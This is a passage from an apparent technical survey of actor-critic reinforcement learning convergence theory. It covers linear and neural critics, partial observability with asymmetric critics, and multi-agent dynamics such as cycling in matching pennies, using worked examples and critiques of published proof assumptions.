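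The failure in the first row occurs partly because the actor cannot represent a policy that comes close to always choosing A. Any positive weight on the feature favours B over A, and any negative weight favours C over both. The highest average reward this actor can reach is about 0.935, at a weight of about 5.1. Natural policy gradient passes this point after about six steps and its average reward then falls to 0.9, whereas ordinary gradient ascent with small steps would stop at the peak.

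Mei and colleagues also give cases in which the actor can represent the best policy but may not learn it. Each case has four actions, with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the same four feature vectors. The cases differ in which vector is assigned to which action.

| Features of A, B, C, D | Error | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.2 | Reaches A | Reaches A |
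| (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 14.3 | Reaches A | Can end at B |
| (−1,0), (0,−2), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.6 | Ends at B | Reached A in the reported run |

No policy can fall short by more than 3 here, so a bound containing an error of 14 is of little use. The errors are also nearly equal although the outcomes differ, so the right condition must depend on the algorithm as well as the features. The speed also depends on both. Mei and colleagues' plot for the first row shows 85 steps of the natural gradient and 8.5 million steps of the ordinary gradient, with the same step size and starting point.

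### When the ordinary gradient finds the best action

The 2023 paper also proposed two conditions for the ordinary softmax gradient. Some weighting of the features had to rank the actions in the same order as their rewards, and each action's feature vector had to have a larger inner product with itself than with any other action's. Mei and colleagues later found a counterexample. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replaced the inner-product condition with a different one.

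One of their examples shows that the ordinary gradient can miss the best action even when the features fit the rewards exactly. Actions A, B and C have rewards 12, 8 and 4 and features (8,0), (2,5) and (2,1). The weights 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly, so the natural gradient finds A. Suppose the ordinary gradient starts with B almost certain, C rare and A far rarer still. Nearly all the improvement then comes from replacing C with B, which differ only in their second feature, so the actor raises its second parameter. Each unit adds 5 to B's score, 1 to C's and nothing to A's. A therefore falls further behind both, and the actor settles on B.

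The missing condition for three actions is

$$(x_B-x_C)\cdot(x_A-x_C)>0,$$

where $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ are the feature vectors. In words, learning that B beats C must also help A against C. In the example the product is −4. Lin and colleagues prove that whenever it is negative, some starting point leads to failure, even if the features can rank the actions correctly.

With more actions there is a whole family of inequalities. Whenever action $i$ earns more than actions $j$ and $k$, the product $(x_i-x_j)\cdot(x_{a^*}-x_k)$ must not be negative, where $a^*$ is the best action. It must be strictly positive if $i$ is the best action or if $j$ and $k$ are the same. A table satisfies all of these. Assuming also that no two actions have the same average reward, Lin and colleagues prove three results:

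- With known rewards and a small enough constant step size, the policy converges to the best action from every start, provided the features can also rank the actions correctly.
- With noisy, sampled rewards, the same conditions and a smaller step size, it does so with probability 1. The expected shortfall after $T$ steps is at most a constant divided by $\mu T$, if $\mu$ is positive. This $\mu$ depends on how rare the best action becomes during training, so it can be minute, like the constant $c$ in the tabular softmax bound.
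- With noisy rewards and any constant step size, the policy still converges with probability 1, and the average shortfall eventually falls as $\log T/T$. This proof does not need the separate ranking condition.

The last result matters because a safe step size in the second result depends on the gaps between the average rewards, which are unknown during learning.

All these theorems concern bandits, which are problems with one state, where an action earns a reward and has no further consequences. Bandits need no critic. With several states, the value of an action depends on what the policy does later, so the order of actions that the features must preserve can change during training. Lin and colleagues leave this case to future work.

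### Very wide networks

A neural network has no fixed features to check. Its hidden layers compute features from the input, and training changes them. The main global proofs get around this by making the network so wide that its features barely move. Close to its initial weights $\theta_0$, a network $f_\theta$ is approximately

$$f_\theta(s,a)\approx f_{\theta_0}(s,a)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(s,a)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),$$

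which is linear in the weights. The gradient at the start plays the role of a fixed feature vector. Under the scaling that these papers use, the rate at which this gradient changes is of order $1/\sqrt m$, where the width $m$ is the number of neurons per hidden layer. A network 100 times wider is therefore about 10 times closer to linear for the same movement of its weights.

*Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019) used this approach for the critic alone, first with two-layer networks and then with deeper ones. Fu, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy*, extended it to deep actors and critics that learn together. Their actor follows a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that penalizes large changes to the policy. In round $k$ the ideal update is

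$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{Q_k(s,a)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a smaller change. The critic then applies the Bellman operator of the new policy to its old estimate once, rather than evaluating the policy fully. The actor always works with an outdated critic, but the operator is a contraction, so old errors fade instead of building up.

With $\beta=\sqrt K$, the average shortfall over $K$ rounds is of order

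$$\frac{\log|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt K}.$$

The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, not to the last round's policy. Fu and colleagues state the constants for linear actors and critics. For five actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a shortfall of 0.1, the leading term alone gives about a billion rounds. The number of fresh samples used in each round also grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, so the total grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Reusing one fixed dataset from a behaviour policy with good coverage would lower the total to $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

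The deep version has a similar rate if the networks have a suitable architecture. The actor and critic use the same architecture and start with the same weights, which makes the critic approximately compatible with the actor. The algorithm also pulls the weights back whenever they leave a ball around their starting point.

The proof of global optimality depends on two assumptions. In the linear theorem, Fu and colleagues assume that the critic can represent the result of every Bellman update exactly. Without this assumption, the bound includes an approximation term, like the general bound at the start. They also assume that training keeps covering the states and actions that the optimal policy uses, so the theorem does not prove that the algorithm explores enough.

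The algorithm is also less simple than its "single-timescale" label suggests. Each round solves two regression problems, one for the actor and one for the critic, and the deep version runs many gradient steps on each. Practical programs often take only one or a few gradient steps on each batch of data.

Later papers improved on the sampling. *Closing the Gap* (2024) proves a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for the final policy, using consecutive, correlated samples and a neural critic, but the critic still trains in an inner loop. *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) studies the fully online case, in which every actor update changes the distribution of the critic's next data. It proves convergence rates for both networks, but only for carefully chosen learning rates and a matching schedule of random exploration.

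### Arbitrary networks, local guarantees

In 2020, Markus Holzleitner and colleagues published a convergence proof for PPO that allows deep networks of any width. The actor learns ever more slowly relative to the critic, as in Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem, and the guarantee is local. A two-timescale argument requires that, for each fixed actor, the critic converges to weights that change smoothly as the actor changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) can rely on this in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* because their critic is linear and converges to a single set of weights for each policy. A neural critic may have many such sets, so a proof has to assume that learning stays near a suitable one, which assumes away much of the difficulty of analysing neural networks.

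### Finite width and a single timescale

Haoxing Tian, Alex Olshevsky and Yannis Paschalidis analysed convergence to a stationary point for multi-layer networks of finite width. *Finite-Time Analysis of Actor-Critic Methods with Deep Neural Network Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their error as of order $T^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}$ after $T$ iterations with $m$ neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. More training does not reduce the second term, and halving it takes a network four times as wide. If the constants are similar, the second term dominates once $T$ exceeds $m$, which happens almost immediately.

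For each actor update, the method of Tian and colleagues runs a new trajectory of random length and uses only its last state and action. At $\gamma=0.99$, each update takes about 100 steps of experience. The analysis also assumes finite numbers of states and actions. Chen and colleagues object that linear functions would suffice in that case, which is true in principle because a table is a linear function. But a theorem for finite problems can still be useful, because some finite problems are too large for a table, such as the board game Go with its roughly $10^{170}$ positions.

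Chen and colleagues' theorem, published at ICLR, allows continuous states and actions. It covers the same single-trajectory loop as Chen and Zhao's theorem, but with neural networks, and the bound has the same form. Ignoring logarithms, the average squared gradient falls as $T^{-1/2}$ down to a level determined by the critic's approximation error, which may be much smaller for a neural critic than for a linear one. The rate no longer depends on the network's width. The guarantee is still only for a stationary point.

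Width remains important inside the proof, which needs the critic to be close enough to linear for its errors to shrink. The condition is $4uh\le\lambda/2$, where $u$ is a bound on several quantities in the algorithm and $h$ measures how fast the critic's gradient changes with its weights. The number $\lambda$ equals $\lambda_1^2\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ measures exploration and $\lambda_1$ comes from the assumption that

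$$\|V_w-V_{w^*}\|\ge\lambda_1\|w-w^*\|$$

for all allowed weights $w$ and the best weights $w^*$. This rules out two distant settings of the weights that compute nearly the same values. Since $h$ falls as $1/\sqrt m$, Chen and colleagues choose a large constant width to satisfy the condition.

That step treats $\lambda$ as fixed, but $\lambda_1$ also depends on the width. Chen and colleagues bound the length of the critic's gradient by a constant that does not grow with $m$. If the critic has $p$ weights, the squared length is a sum over $p$ perpendicular directions, so at least one direction contributes at most a fraction $1/p$ of it on average over states. Moving the weights in that direction hardly changes the critic, so $\lambda_1^2$ is at most a constant divided by $p$. Even with one hidden layer, $p$ is proportional to $m$, so $\lambda$ falls at least as fast as $1/m$. The bound on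 $h$ falls only as $1/\sqrt m$, so widening the network makes the condition harder to meet. The algorithm may still work well, but the theorem probably applies to far fewer networks than its wording suggests.

The theorem also keeps the critic's weights within a fixed distance of their random starting values. In this set-up, a critic with three inputs and two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 16,768 trainable weights. The vector of their initial values has a typical length of about 130, so a maximum distance of 1, for example, would allow a change of less than 1% of that length. Networks used in practice have no such limit, and much of their usefulness comes from learning features that were not there at the start.

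Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum. The average squared gradient fell as $T^{-0.51}$, close to the predicted $T^{-0.5}$. The match is encouraging, but the actor drew its actions from a Gaussian distribution, whose scores are unbounded, while the theorem requires bounded scores, as a truncated Gaussian would have.

On six simulated robots, the average reward was higher with every neural critic tested than with a linear critic, though the linear critic had only six fixed features. Wider networks did not always increase the reward, which for the four-legged "Ant" was 1,587 with 128 neurons per layer and 949 with 512.

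The table compares the main routes. All of them concern a single agent that sees the full state.

| Proof | Width | Data | Other main assumptions | Target | Main gap from practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Very wide, weights near their start | Fresh independent samples each round | Coverage of the optimal policy's choices | Best policy, averaged over rounds | Solves two regressions per round |
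| Holzleitner and colleagues | Any | Complete episodes | Ever slower actor, well-behaved critic near a resting point | Local solution | Behaviour of the critic is assumed |
| Tian and colleagues | Finite, with an error of order $m^{-1/2}$ | New random-length trajectory for each actor update | Finite states and actions | Stationary point | Discards most of the actor's experience |
| Chen and colleagues | Large constant, critic near its start | One continuous trajectory | Distinct weights give distinct values, uniform exploration | Stationary point, up to critic error | Width condition may fail as networks grow |

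## What changes when a single agent cannot see the full state?

The theorems for linear and neural critics assume that the agent sees the full state. An agent that sees only observations can still follow the true policy gradient if each update uses the complete return after an action. A critic that bootstraps on observations can update the actor in the wrong direction, even with a separate table entry for every observation and unlimited data.

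### Complete returns still give the gradient

Let $z_t$ be whatever the agent uses to choose its action at step $t$, such as the latest observation, a memory of earlier ones or the whole history. The probability of an episode is a product of factors for how the state changes, what the agent observes and how it acts. Only the action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a_t|z_t)$ depend on the actor's parameters, so the others drop out of the gradient of the logarithm. This leaves

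$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|z_t)\,G_t\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. The hidden state affects the rewards, but the agent doesn't need to know it to compute the update. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024), in *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs*, derive the same formula with the action value of the full history in place of $G_t$.

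Gradient ascent on such samples searches for a stationary point among the policies that the agent's memory allows. That point may be a poor policy, as it was for the left-right agent that forgot its first move. Complete returns are also noisy, which is the usual reason for adding a critic.

### Why bootstrapping on observations fails

Suppose an agent can press a button, for a reward of −0.2, before it walks down a corridor. At the far end it receives 1 if it pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and the corridor looks the same either way. Without discounting, the return is 0.8 for pressing and 0 for not pressing.

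If the agent presses half the time, the average return is 0.5 from the corridor and 0.4 from the start. A critic with one table entry per observation learns both values correctly. But the temporal-difference error is $-0.2+0.5-0.4=-0.1$ after pressing and $0+0.5-0.4=0.1$ after not pressing, so the actor learns not to press. The corridor's value then falls, but this doesn't help, because both actions lead to the same observation and the error for pressing is therefore always 0.2 lower. The actor ends up with the worst possible policy. If the actor used complete returns instead, the corrections would be 0.4 for pressing and −0.4 for not pressing, and the agent would learn to press.

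Bootstrapping works only if the next observation summarizes everything in the past that affects future rewards. If an agent's later reward depends on whether it pressed a button, but the corridor it sees next looks the same either way, the critic averages over episodes in which the agent pressed the button and episodes in which it didn't.

The critic may still converge. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, proves this for one-step temporal-difference learning with linear features and a fixed policy, provided that long-run averages exist and the influence of the past fades quickly enough. The critic converges to the solution it would find in an auxiliary Markov decision process, whose rewards and transitions are the long-run averages for each observation and action. In the button example, the corridor in this auxiliary process gives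 a reward of 1 with probability one half whatever the agent did earlier, so pressing the button only loses 0.2. Changing the policy also changes the auxiliary process, so convergence of the critic does not imply that an actor using it will improve.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculates exactly how much harm partial observability does in a small control problem. The agent tries to keep a visible quantity near zero while a hidden variable keeps pushing it away, and it is penalized for both deviations and control effort. At the default settings, the best policy without memory incurs a penalty only 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's. But the average actor-critic update is zero only at a different policy, which reacts to deviations 15 times as strongly as the best memoryless policy and incurs a 35% higher penalty.

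Function approximation is not the cause, because the critic's features can represent the true values. The hidden variable restores the deviations that the control removes, which makes them look persistent. The critic can represent this only by greatly overestimating the penalty for large deviations, with a curvature of 16.7 instead of 1.11, and the actor responds by correcting more strongly. In six simulated runs that started at the best memoryless policy, the actor moved away every time. Gözel does not prove that such runs converge to the calculated resting point. The resting point moved back to the optimum when the learner collected more rewards before relying on the critic's estimate. In the neural-network experiments, a memory of past observations did not help.

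### Remembering everything

The complete history restores the Markov property. The next history is the current one plus an action and an observation, and the probability of that observation depends only on the current history and action. A table with one entry per history could therefore replace the state table in the earlier proofs. But with two actions and three observations, every step multiplies the number of possible histories by 6. After ten steps there are $6^{10}$, about 60 million, and after twenty about $3.7\times10^{15}$. The agent would also have to visit each history often enough to learn its values.

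Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-hard, even when the planner knows the complete model. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and few computer scientists expect all of these to have polynomial-time solutions. A better data structure therefore probably cannot make planning efficient in general.

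Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that there are statistical barriers too. For example, if a lock opens only after one particular sequence of 30 left or right turns and gives no feedback before that, the agent has to search about a billion sequences. If it could see after each turn whether the sequence was still correct, it would need at most 31 attempts. Positive results for POMDPs therefore either apply only to restricted problems or include an error that more data won't remove.

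### Replacing the history with something smaller

| Substitute | What the agent keeps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finite window | The last $n$ actions and observations | Older events vanish, and the number of windows still grows exponentially in $n$ |
| Internal memory | One of a finite number of memory states, which changes by a set rule | A poor rule discards what matters |
| Recurrent network | A list of numbers that learned weights update at every step | Training over long delays is hard |
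| Belief state | A probability for each hidden state | Exact updates need a model, and beliefs vary continuously |

A belief state $b$ loses nothing that an optimal policy needs. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s')\propto\Phi(o|s')\sum_sP(s'|s,a)\,b(s),$$

where $\Phi(o|s')$ is the probability of the observation in state $s'$. The 3/4 probability that a bet in Kuhn poker means a king is an example of a belief.

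Cayci, He and Srikant (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Natural Actor-Critic for POMDPs*, analyse an agent that acts on its latest observation and an internal memory state. The memory rule is fixed in advance, the critic is linear, and the softmax actor uses linear scores and natural-gradient steps. The critic adds up $m$ rewards before it bootstraps. After $T$ actor updates,

$$(1-\gamma)\min_{t<T}\mathbb E\,[J^*-J(\theta_t)]\le\underbrace{\frac{\log|A|+R^2}{\sqrt T}}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{8\bar C\,(\epsilon_{\text{critic}}+\epsilon_{\text{actor}})}_{\text{approximation and sampling}}+\underbrace{2\epsilon_{\text{inf}}}_{\text{inference}}.$$

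$J^*$ is the value of the best policy with the same memory, and $R$ limits the size of the weights. The guarantee applies to the best policy found so far.

Quadrupling the number of actor updates halves the optimization term. The middle term combines sampling noise with the approximation error of the features. The factor $\bar C$, which the theorem assumes stays finite, measures poor exploration, like the distribution mismatch coefficient in the tabular case.

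The critic's error also includes an aliasing error, which comes from bootstrapping on memory states that stand for several different situations. The bound on this aliasing error shrinks as $\gamma^{m/2}$, where $m$ is the number of lookahead steps, so at $\gamma=0.9$ another 44 steps make the bound about ten times smaller. This agrees with Gözel's finding about lookahead. In the button example, two steps are enough.

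The inference term is

$$\epsilon_{\text{inf}}=\mathbb E^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\,\|b_k-\hat b_k\|_{\text{TV}}\Big],$$

where $b_k$ is the belief based on the whole history and $\hat b_k$ is the belief based only on what the agent retains. The total variation distance $\|\cdot\|_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to any event. Neither more data nor longer lookahead reduces this term, and it quickly swamps the bound. At $\gamma=0.9$, an average distance of 0.05 makes $2\epsilon_{\text{inf}}$ equal to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the left-hand side can never exceed 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing.

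Cayci and colleagues show that the inference term shrinks geometrically as a sliding window grows, under two conditions. The hidden process must keep mixing, so that old information loses its relevance, and the best policy must keep randomizing over the same actions in all situations. A corridor longer than the window would break the first condition, because the button would still matter after it had dropped out of the window. Longer windows also create more situations to explore, which can raise $\bar C$.

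### Recurrent policies and neural critics

Cayci and Eryilmaz replace the fixed memory rule with recurrent networks for the actor and the critic. At each step, a recurrent network takes its previous output and the new observation as input, using the same weights every time. As in the earlier proofs for very wide networks, the weights stay close to their random starting values. The data are independent episodes cut off after $T$ steps.

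The result depends on a number $q$, the largest recurrent weight multiplied by the steepest slope of the activation function. It bounds the factor by which an old observation's influence can change at each step. If $q<1$, that influence fades, and the numbers of neurons and critic updates needed for an error $\varepsilon$ are both of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $q>1$, both numbers grow as $q^T$, which is about 14,000 for $q=1.1$ and $T=100$. The method is therefore efficient for problems in which recent events matter most.

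The bound on the policy also contains the largest ratio of a $T$-step episode's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the current policy. If the current policy chooses uniformly at random between two actions and the optimal policy is deterministic, this ratio is $2^T$, or about $10^{15}$ after 50 steps. A compact network removes the table of histories, but the exploration assumption can reintroduce exponential growth in $T$.

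Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, train their critic on consecutive steps of an agent that restarts at random times, rather than on independent samples. The critic is a deep network whose input is a window of the last $\ell$ actions and observations. They assume filter stability, meaning that any two histories with the same window lead to beliefs at most $(1-\rho)^\ell$ apart, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They also assume that the current policy keeps covering what the best window-based policy does.

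With suitable settings, the regret after $N$ interactions is of order $N^{5/6}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This regret is relative to the best policy of any kind, including those with unlimited memory. The average regret per interaction falls as $N^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

Only the critic benefits from function approximation in this theorem. The actor's update adjusts the action probabilities separately for every possible window, as a table would. For a million interactions and $\rho=0.1$, the theorem requires windows of 44 steps and at least $N^2$, or $10^{12}$, neurons per layer. With two actions and three observations, there are about $10^{34}$ possible windows of that length. Much shorter windows can work in practice. In Huang and colleagues' test maze, which has 11 states and 7 observations, a window of two steps did almost as well as one of four.

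### A critic that sees the hidden state

An agent that trains in a simulator can use information it will lack later. In asymmetric actor-critic methods, the critic receives the true state during training, while the actor receives only the information that will be available afterwards. The agent no longer needs the critic once training ends.

Giving the critic only the state biases the actor. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors. The agent can reach the doors through an empty room, or take a penalty of 0.2 to go through a room with a sign that shows where the reward is. If it follows the sign when it has seen it and guesses otherwise, its expected return is 0.5 through the empty room and 0.8 through the room with the sign. But at the doors, the state consists of the agent's position and the reward's location, which are the same whichever way it came. A state-only critic has one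 value for both cases, so bootstrapping makes the two rooms look equally good. Going past the sign then seems to lose 0.2 for no benefit, and the actor learns to avoid it.

The button example went wrong because the observation left out part of the state. A state-only critic instead leaves out what the agent knows, which affects how the agent will act. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give the critic both the history and the state. Its values, averaged over the states possible given the history, equal the ordinary history values, so the policy gradient remains correct. In the door example, this critic would assign 1 to an agent that has read the sign and 0.5 to one that hasn't. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the approach to any training signal that depends on the state, so the critic doesn't need the full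 state.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares a critic that sees both the state and the agent's memory with the ordinary critic. It uses the setting of Cayci and colleagues, and makes minor corrections to their proof. The state and memory together have the Markov property, so the critic that sees both can bootstrap safely. The aliasing and inference terms in its bound are both zero.

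However, the fitting term may grow, because the actor's update has to fit the critic's advantages using only the agent's memory, and advantages that depend on the hidden state are harder to fit. The forgetful left-right agent earns 1 for left-left and 2 for right-right. Suppose it goes right 30% of the time. For the second move, a critic that sees the first one values right at 1 less than left if the first move was left, and 2 more if it was right. The actor cannot tell these cases apart, so its update averages them, $0.7\times(-1)+0.3\times2=-0.1$, and it still drifts towards left-left. An ordinary critic with exact values would give the same −0.1. In this example, the asymmetric critic moves the error from the inference term to the fitting term without changing where learning ends.

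The comparison is also between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that asymmetric learning is faster. It does identify a plausible advantage when the agent's memory merges many different situations. For recurrent actors, *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) says the existing theory offers several hypotheses about the benefits.

### Polynomial data under observability

Cai and colleagues obtain a much stronger guarantee by restricting the POMDP. Their condition, observability, requires that different beliefs about the state lead to measurably different observations. Let $\mathbb O$ be the matrix whose row for each state lists the probabilities of the observations there. For some $\omega>0$ and any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

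$$\|\mathbb O^\top b-\mathbb O^\top b'\|_1\ge\omega\,\|b-b'\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. (Cai and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $\omega$.) With two states and a sensor that identifies the right one 80% of the time, $\omega$ is 0.6. A perfect sensor has $\omega=1$, and a sensor that guesses has $\omega=0$. The corridor after the button fails the condition because it looks the same in both states.

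Even in observable POMDPs, the standard tabular asymmetric algorithm can need more than a polynomial number of episodes to find a near-optimal policy. It does little computation per episode, so if a polynomial number of episodes were always enough, it would always finish in polynomial time. Standard hardness assumptions imply that no algorithm can do this for all observable POMDPs.

The remedy is to do more computation with the same data. The agent first explores using policies that see the state, and estimates how states change and what observations they produce. It redirects the probability of states that are too rare to learn about, so that the estimated model remains observable. From this model it computes an approximate belief $\hat b(s|z)$ for every window $z$ of recent actions and observations. The actor then updates all windows at once, including those that never occurred in the data:

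$$\pi_{k+1}(a|z)\propto\pi_k(a|z)\exp\Big(\eta\sum_s\hat b(s|z)\,Q_k(z,s,a)\Big).$$

The critic $Q_k$ takes the state and the window as input, and averaging over the belief removes the part that the actor does not observe. The critic's estimates include exploration bonuses, so the theorem does not have to assume that the policy already covers the right situations.

With high probability, the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best history-dependent one. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the episode length $H$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\omega$ and the numbers of states, actions and observations. Without access to the state during training, known algorithms for observable POMDPs need a quasi-polynomial amount of data, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

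The algorithm still takes quasi-polynomial time, which Cai and colleagues note is unavoidable even when planning with a known model. It has to process every window, and the windows must have a length of order $\omega^{-4}\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)$. With two actions, two observations and $\omega=0.6$, the number of windows grows roughly as the 11th power of $|S|H/\varepsilon$, even if the unspecified constant in the window length is only 1. The experiments on general POMDPs used at most three states and ten steps. The actor-critic guarantee and the paper's multiagent algorithms are tabular, and the multiagent algorithms need further conditions on what the agents share.

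## What changes when several agents learn at once?

If all players but one keep their policies fixed in a Markov game, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The others' moves are part of the environment's randomness, and the single-agent theorems apply. Once the others learn too, each of their updates changes that decision process. Updating the actors more slowly than the critics solves part of the problem, because the critics can then keep track of the changing environment. But the actors may never converge, even with perfect critics.

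### A cycle in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

Write the probabilities of heads as $1/2+u$ for player 1 and $1/2+v$ for player 2. The coins match with probability $1/2+2uv$, so player 1's expected payoff is $4uv$ and player 2's is $-4uv$. Player 1's gradient is $4v$ and player 2's is $-4u$. With a step size of 0.05, simultaneous updates give

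$$u\leftarrow u+0.2v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-0.2u.$$

The squared distance from equilibrium becomes $(u+0.2v)^2+(v-0.2u)^2=1.04\,(u^2+v^2)$, so each step moves the pair about 2% farther away. Each step also rotates the pair about 11 degrees around the equilibrium, so a full lap takes about 32 steps. From $u=0.1$ and $v=0$, the distance nearly doubles in the first lap, and player 2's probability of heads reaches 1 at step 86.

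Smaller steps only slow the players' spiral away from equilibrium. Each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by $1+16\eta^2$, which is always above 1, so the shrinking step sizes used in the single-agent theorems never bring them closer. This happens even though the game has no hidden information and the gradients are exact.

A single agent's gradient ascent cannot circle like this because it increases a single function. If $4v$ and $-4u$ were the partial derivatives of one function of $u$ and $v$, its mixed second derivative would have to be both 4 and −4. Most games have no single function whose partial derivatives are the agents' gradients. Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof relies on the average reward rising until the gradient vanishes, and the agents here have no common reward.

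### Why the averages may still converge

Adding up the updates of $u$ over $T$ steps gives $u_T-u_0=0.2\,(v_0+\dots+v_{T-1})$. The average of $v$ is therefore $(u_T-u_0)/(0.2T)$, which shrinks as $T$ grows because $u$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5. In the first lap, the averages of $u$ and $v$ are only about 0.001 and 0.014, although the distance from equilibrium grows from 0.10 to 0.19.

This sum no longer works once a probability reaches 0 or 1. But Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that the average regret of gradient ascent still goes to zero if the steps shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, so the average policies approach equilibrium in a one-state zero-sum game. With several states, a plain average of the action probabilities can be misleading, as in the example of the two rounds with a queen, so results about the current policy are more useful in Markov games.

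### Zero-sum games

An actor that steps towards a best response, as in actor-critic fictitious play, can turn the spiral inwards. Suppose $u=0.3$ and $v=0.2$, and each player moves a tenth of the way towards its best response. Player 1 wants to match, so it moves towards heads, raising $u$ to 0.32. Player 2 wants to differ, so it moves towards tails, lowering $v$ to 0.13. The exploitability, $2(|u|+|v|)$ in this game, falls from 1 to 0.9 because the pulls towards heads and tails cancel in the sum, leaving a 10% reduction. The players overshoot slightly when $u$ or $v$ changes sign, but shrinking steps remove that error.

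With many states, the players also have to learn values. In a zero-sum game, changing every payoff by at most $e$ changes the value of the game by at most $e$. Lloyd Shapley used this in 1953 to show that the zero-sum version of the Bellman operator is a contraction for every $\gamma<1$. *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020) uses this result to prove the fictitious-play theorem described earlier, in which players observe each other's actions. Each player updates its own value beliefs, so the two players' estimates for a state need not add up to zero, and the players may temporarily be responding to a game that is not zero-sum. The proof shows that the sums tend to zero, so the beliefs can still converge to a stationary equilibrium, one in which each policy depends only on the current state.

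The method in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* needs less information, since each agent observes only the state, its own action and its own reward. After $k$ steps, the step sizes of its fast critic, actor and slow critic could be, for example, $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.95}$ and $k^{-1}$. The fast critic divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so that its estimates for rare and common actions are updated at the same average rate. The actor moves towards the action with the highest estimate, but a fraction $\epsilon$ of its behaviour remains random.

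Because this exploration never stops, the guarantee is for an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the limit, the most that any agent can gain by deviating is

$$\frac{2\epsilon\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. In simulated games with three states, $\epsilon=0.002$, $\gamma=0.8$ and rewards of at most 1, this bound is 0.1, and the measured gain fell below it within 10 million steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound would be 40, when no policy can earn more than 100 in total. The theorem also requires that any state can follow any other in a single step, whatever the agents do. Few board games, for instance, meet this condition.

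### Shared rewards

If all agents receive the same reward, their gradients together form the gradient of one objective, and the single-agent argument applies again. Markov potential games generalize this case. As in one-shot potential games, a single function tracks every agent's incentive to deviate. Fox and colleagues proved in 2022 that agents who independently follow the natural policy gradient always converge in these games.

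The agents may reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose two agents each choose left or right once. Both receive 1 if they both go left, 2 if they both go right, and 0 otherwise. If they go right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their gradients are $3q-1$ and $3p-1$. From $p=q=0.3$, both learn to go left. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. The forgetful left-right agent got stuck in the same way, but here giving each agent a full table does not help, because both agents must change together to do better.

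The actor-dual-critic method also reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with any number of agents who share a reward. The proof for zero-sum games does not apply here, because different equilibria can have different values and the value update need not be a contraction. The proof for shared rewards shows that the value estimates hardly ever fall as the actors move towards better actions. Because the estimates are also bounded, they converge.

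One step of this proof seems to need repair. It bounds the disagreement between the agents' value estimates by a multiple of $1/k$, but the recursion behind the bound supports a rate no faster than $k^{-(1-\gamma)}$. An actor step size of $k^{-\rho}$ with $\rho>\gamma$ would probably fix this.

### Cooperation over a network

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that may have different rewards but share the goal of maximizing the average reward across all of them. Each agent sees the state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward.

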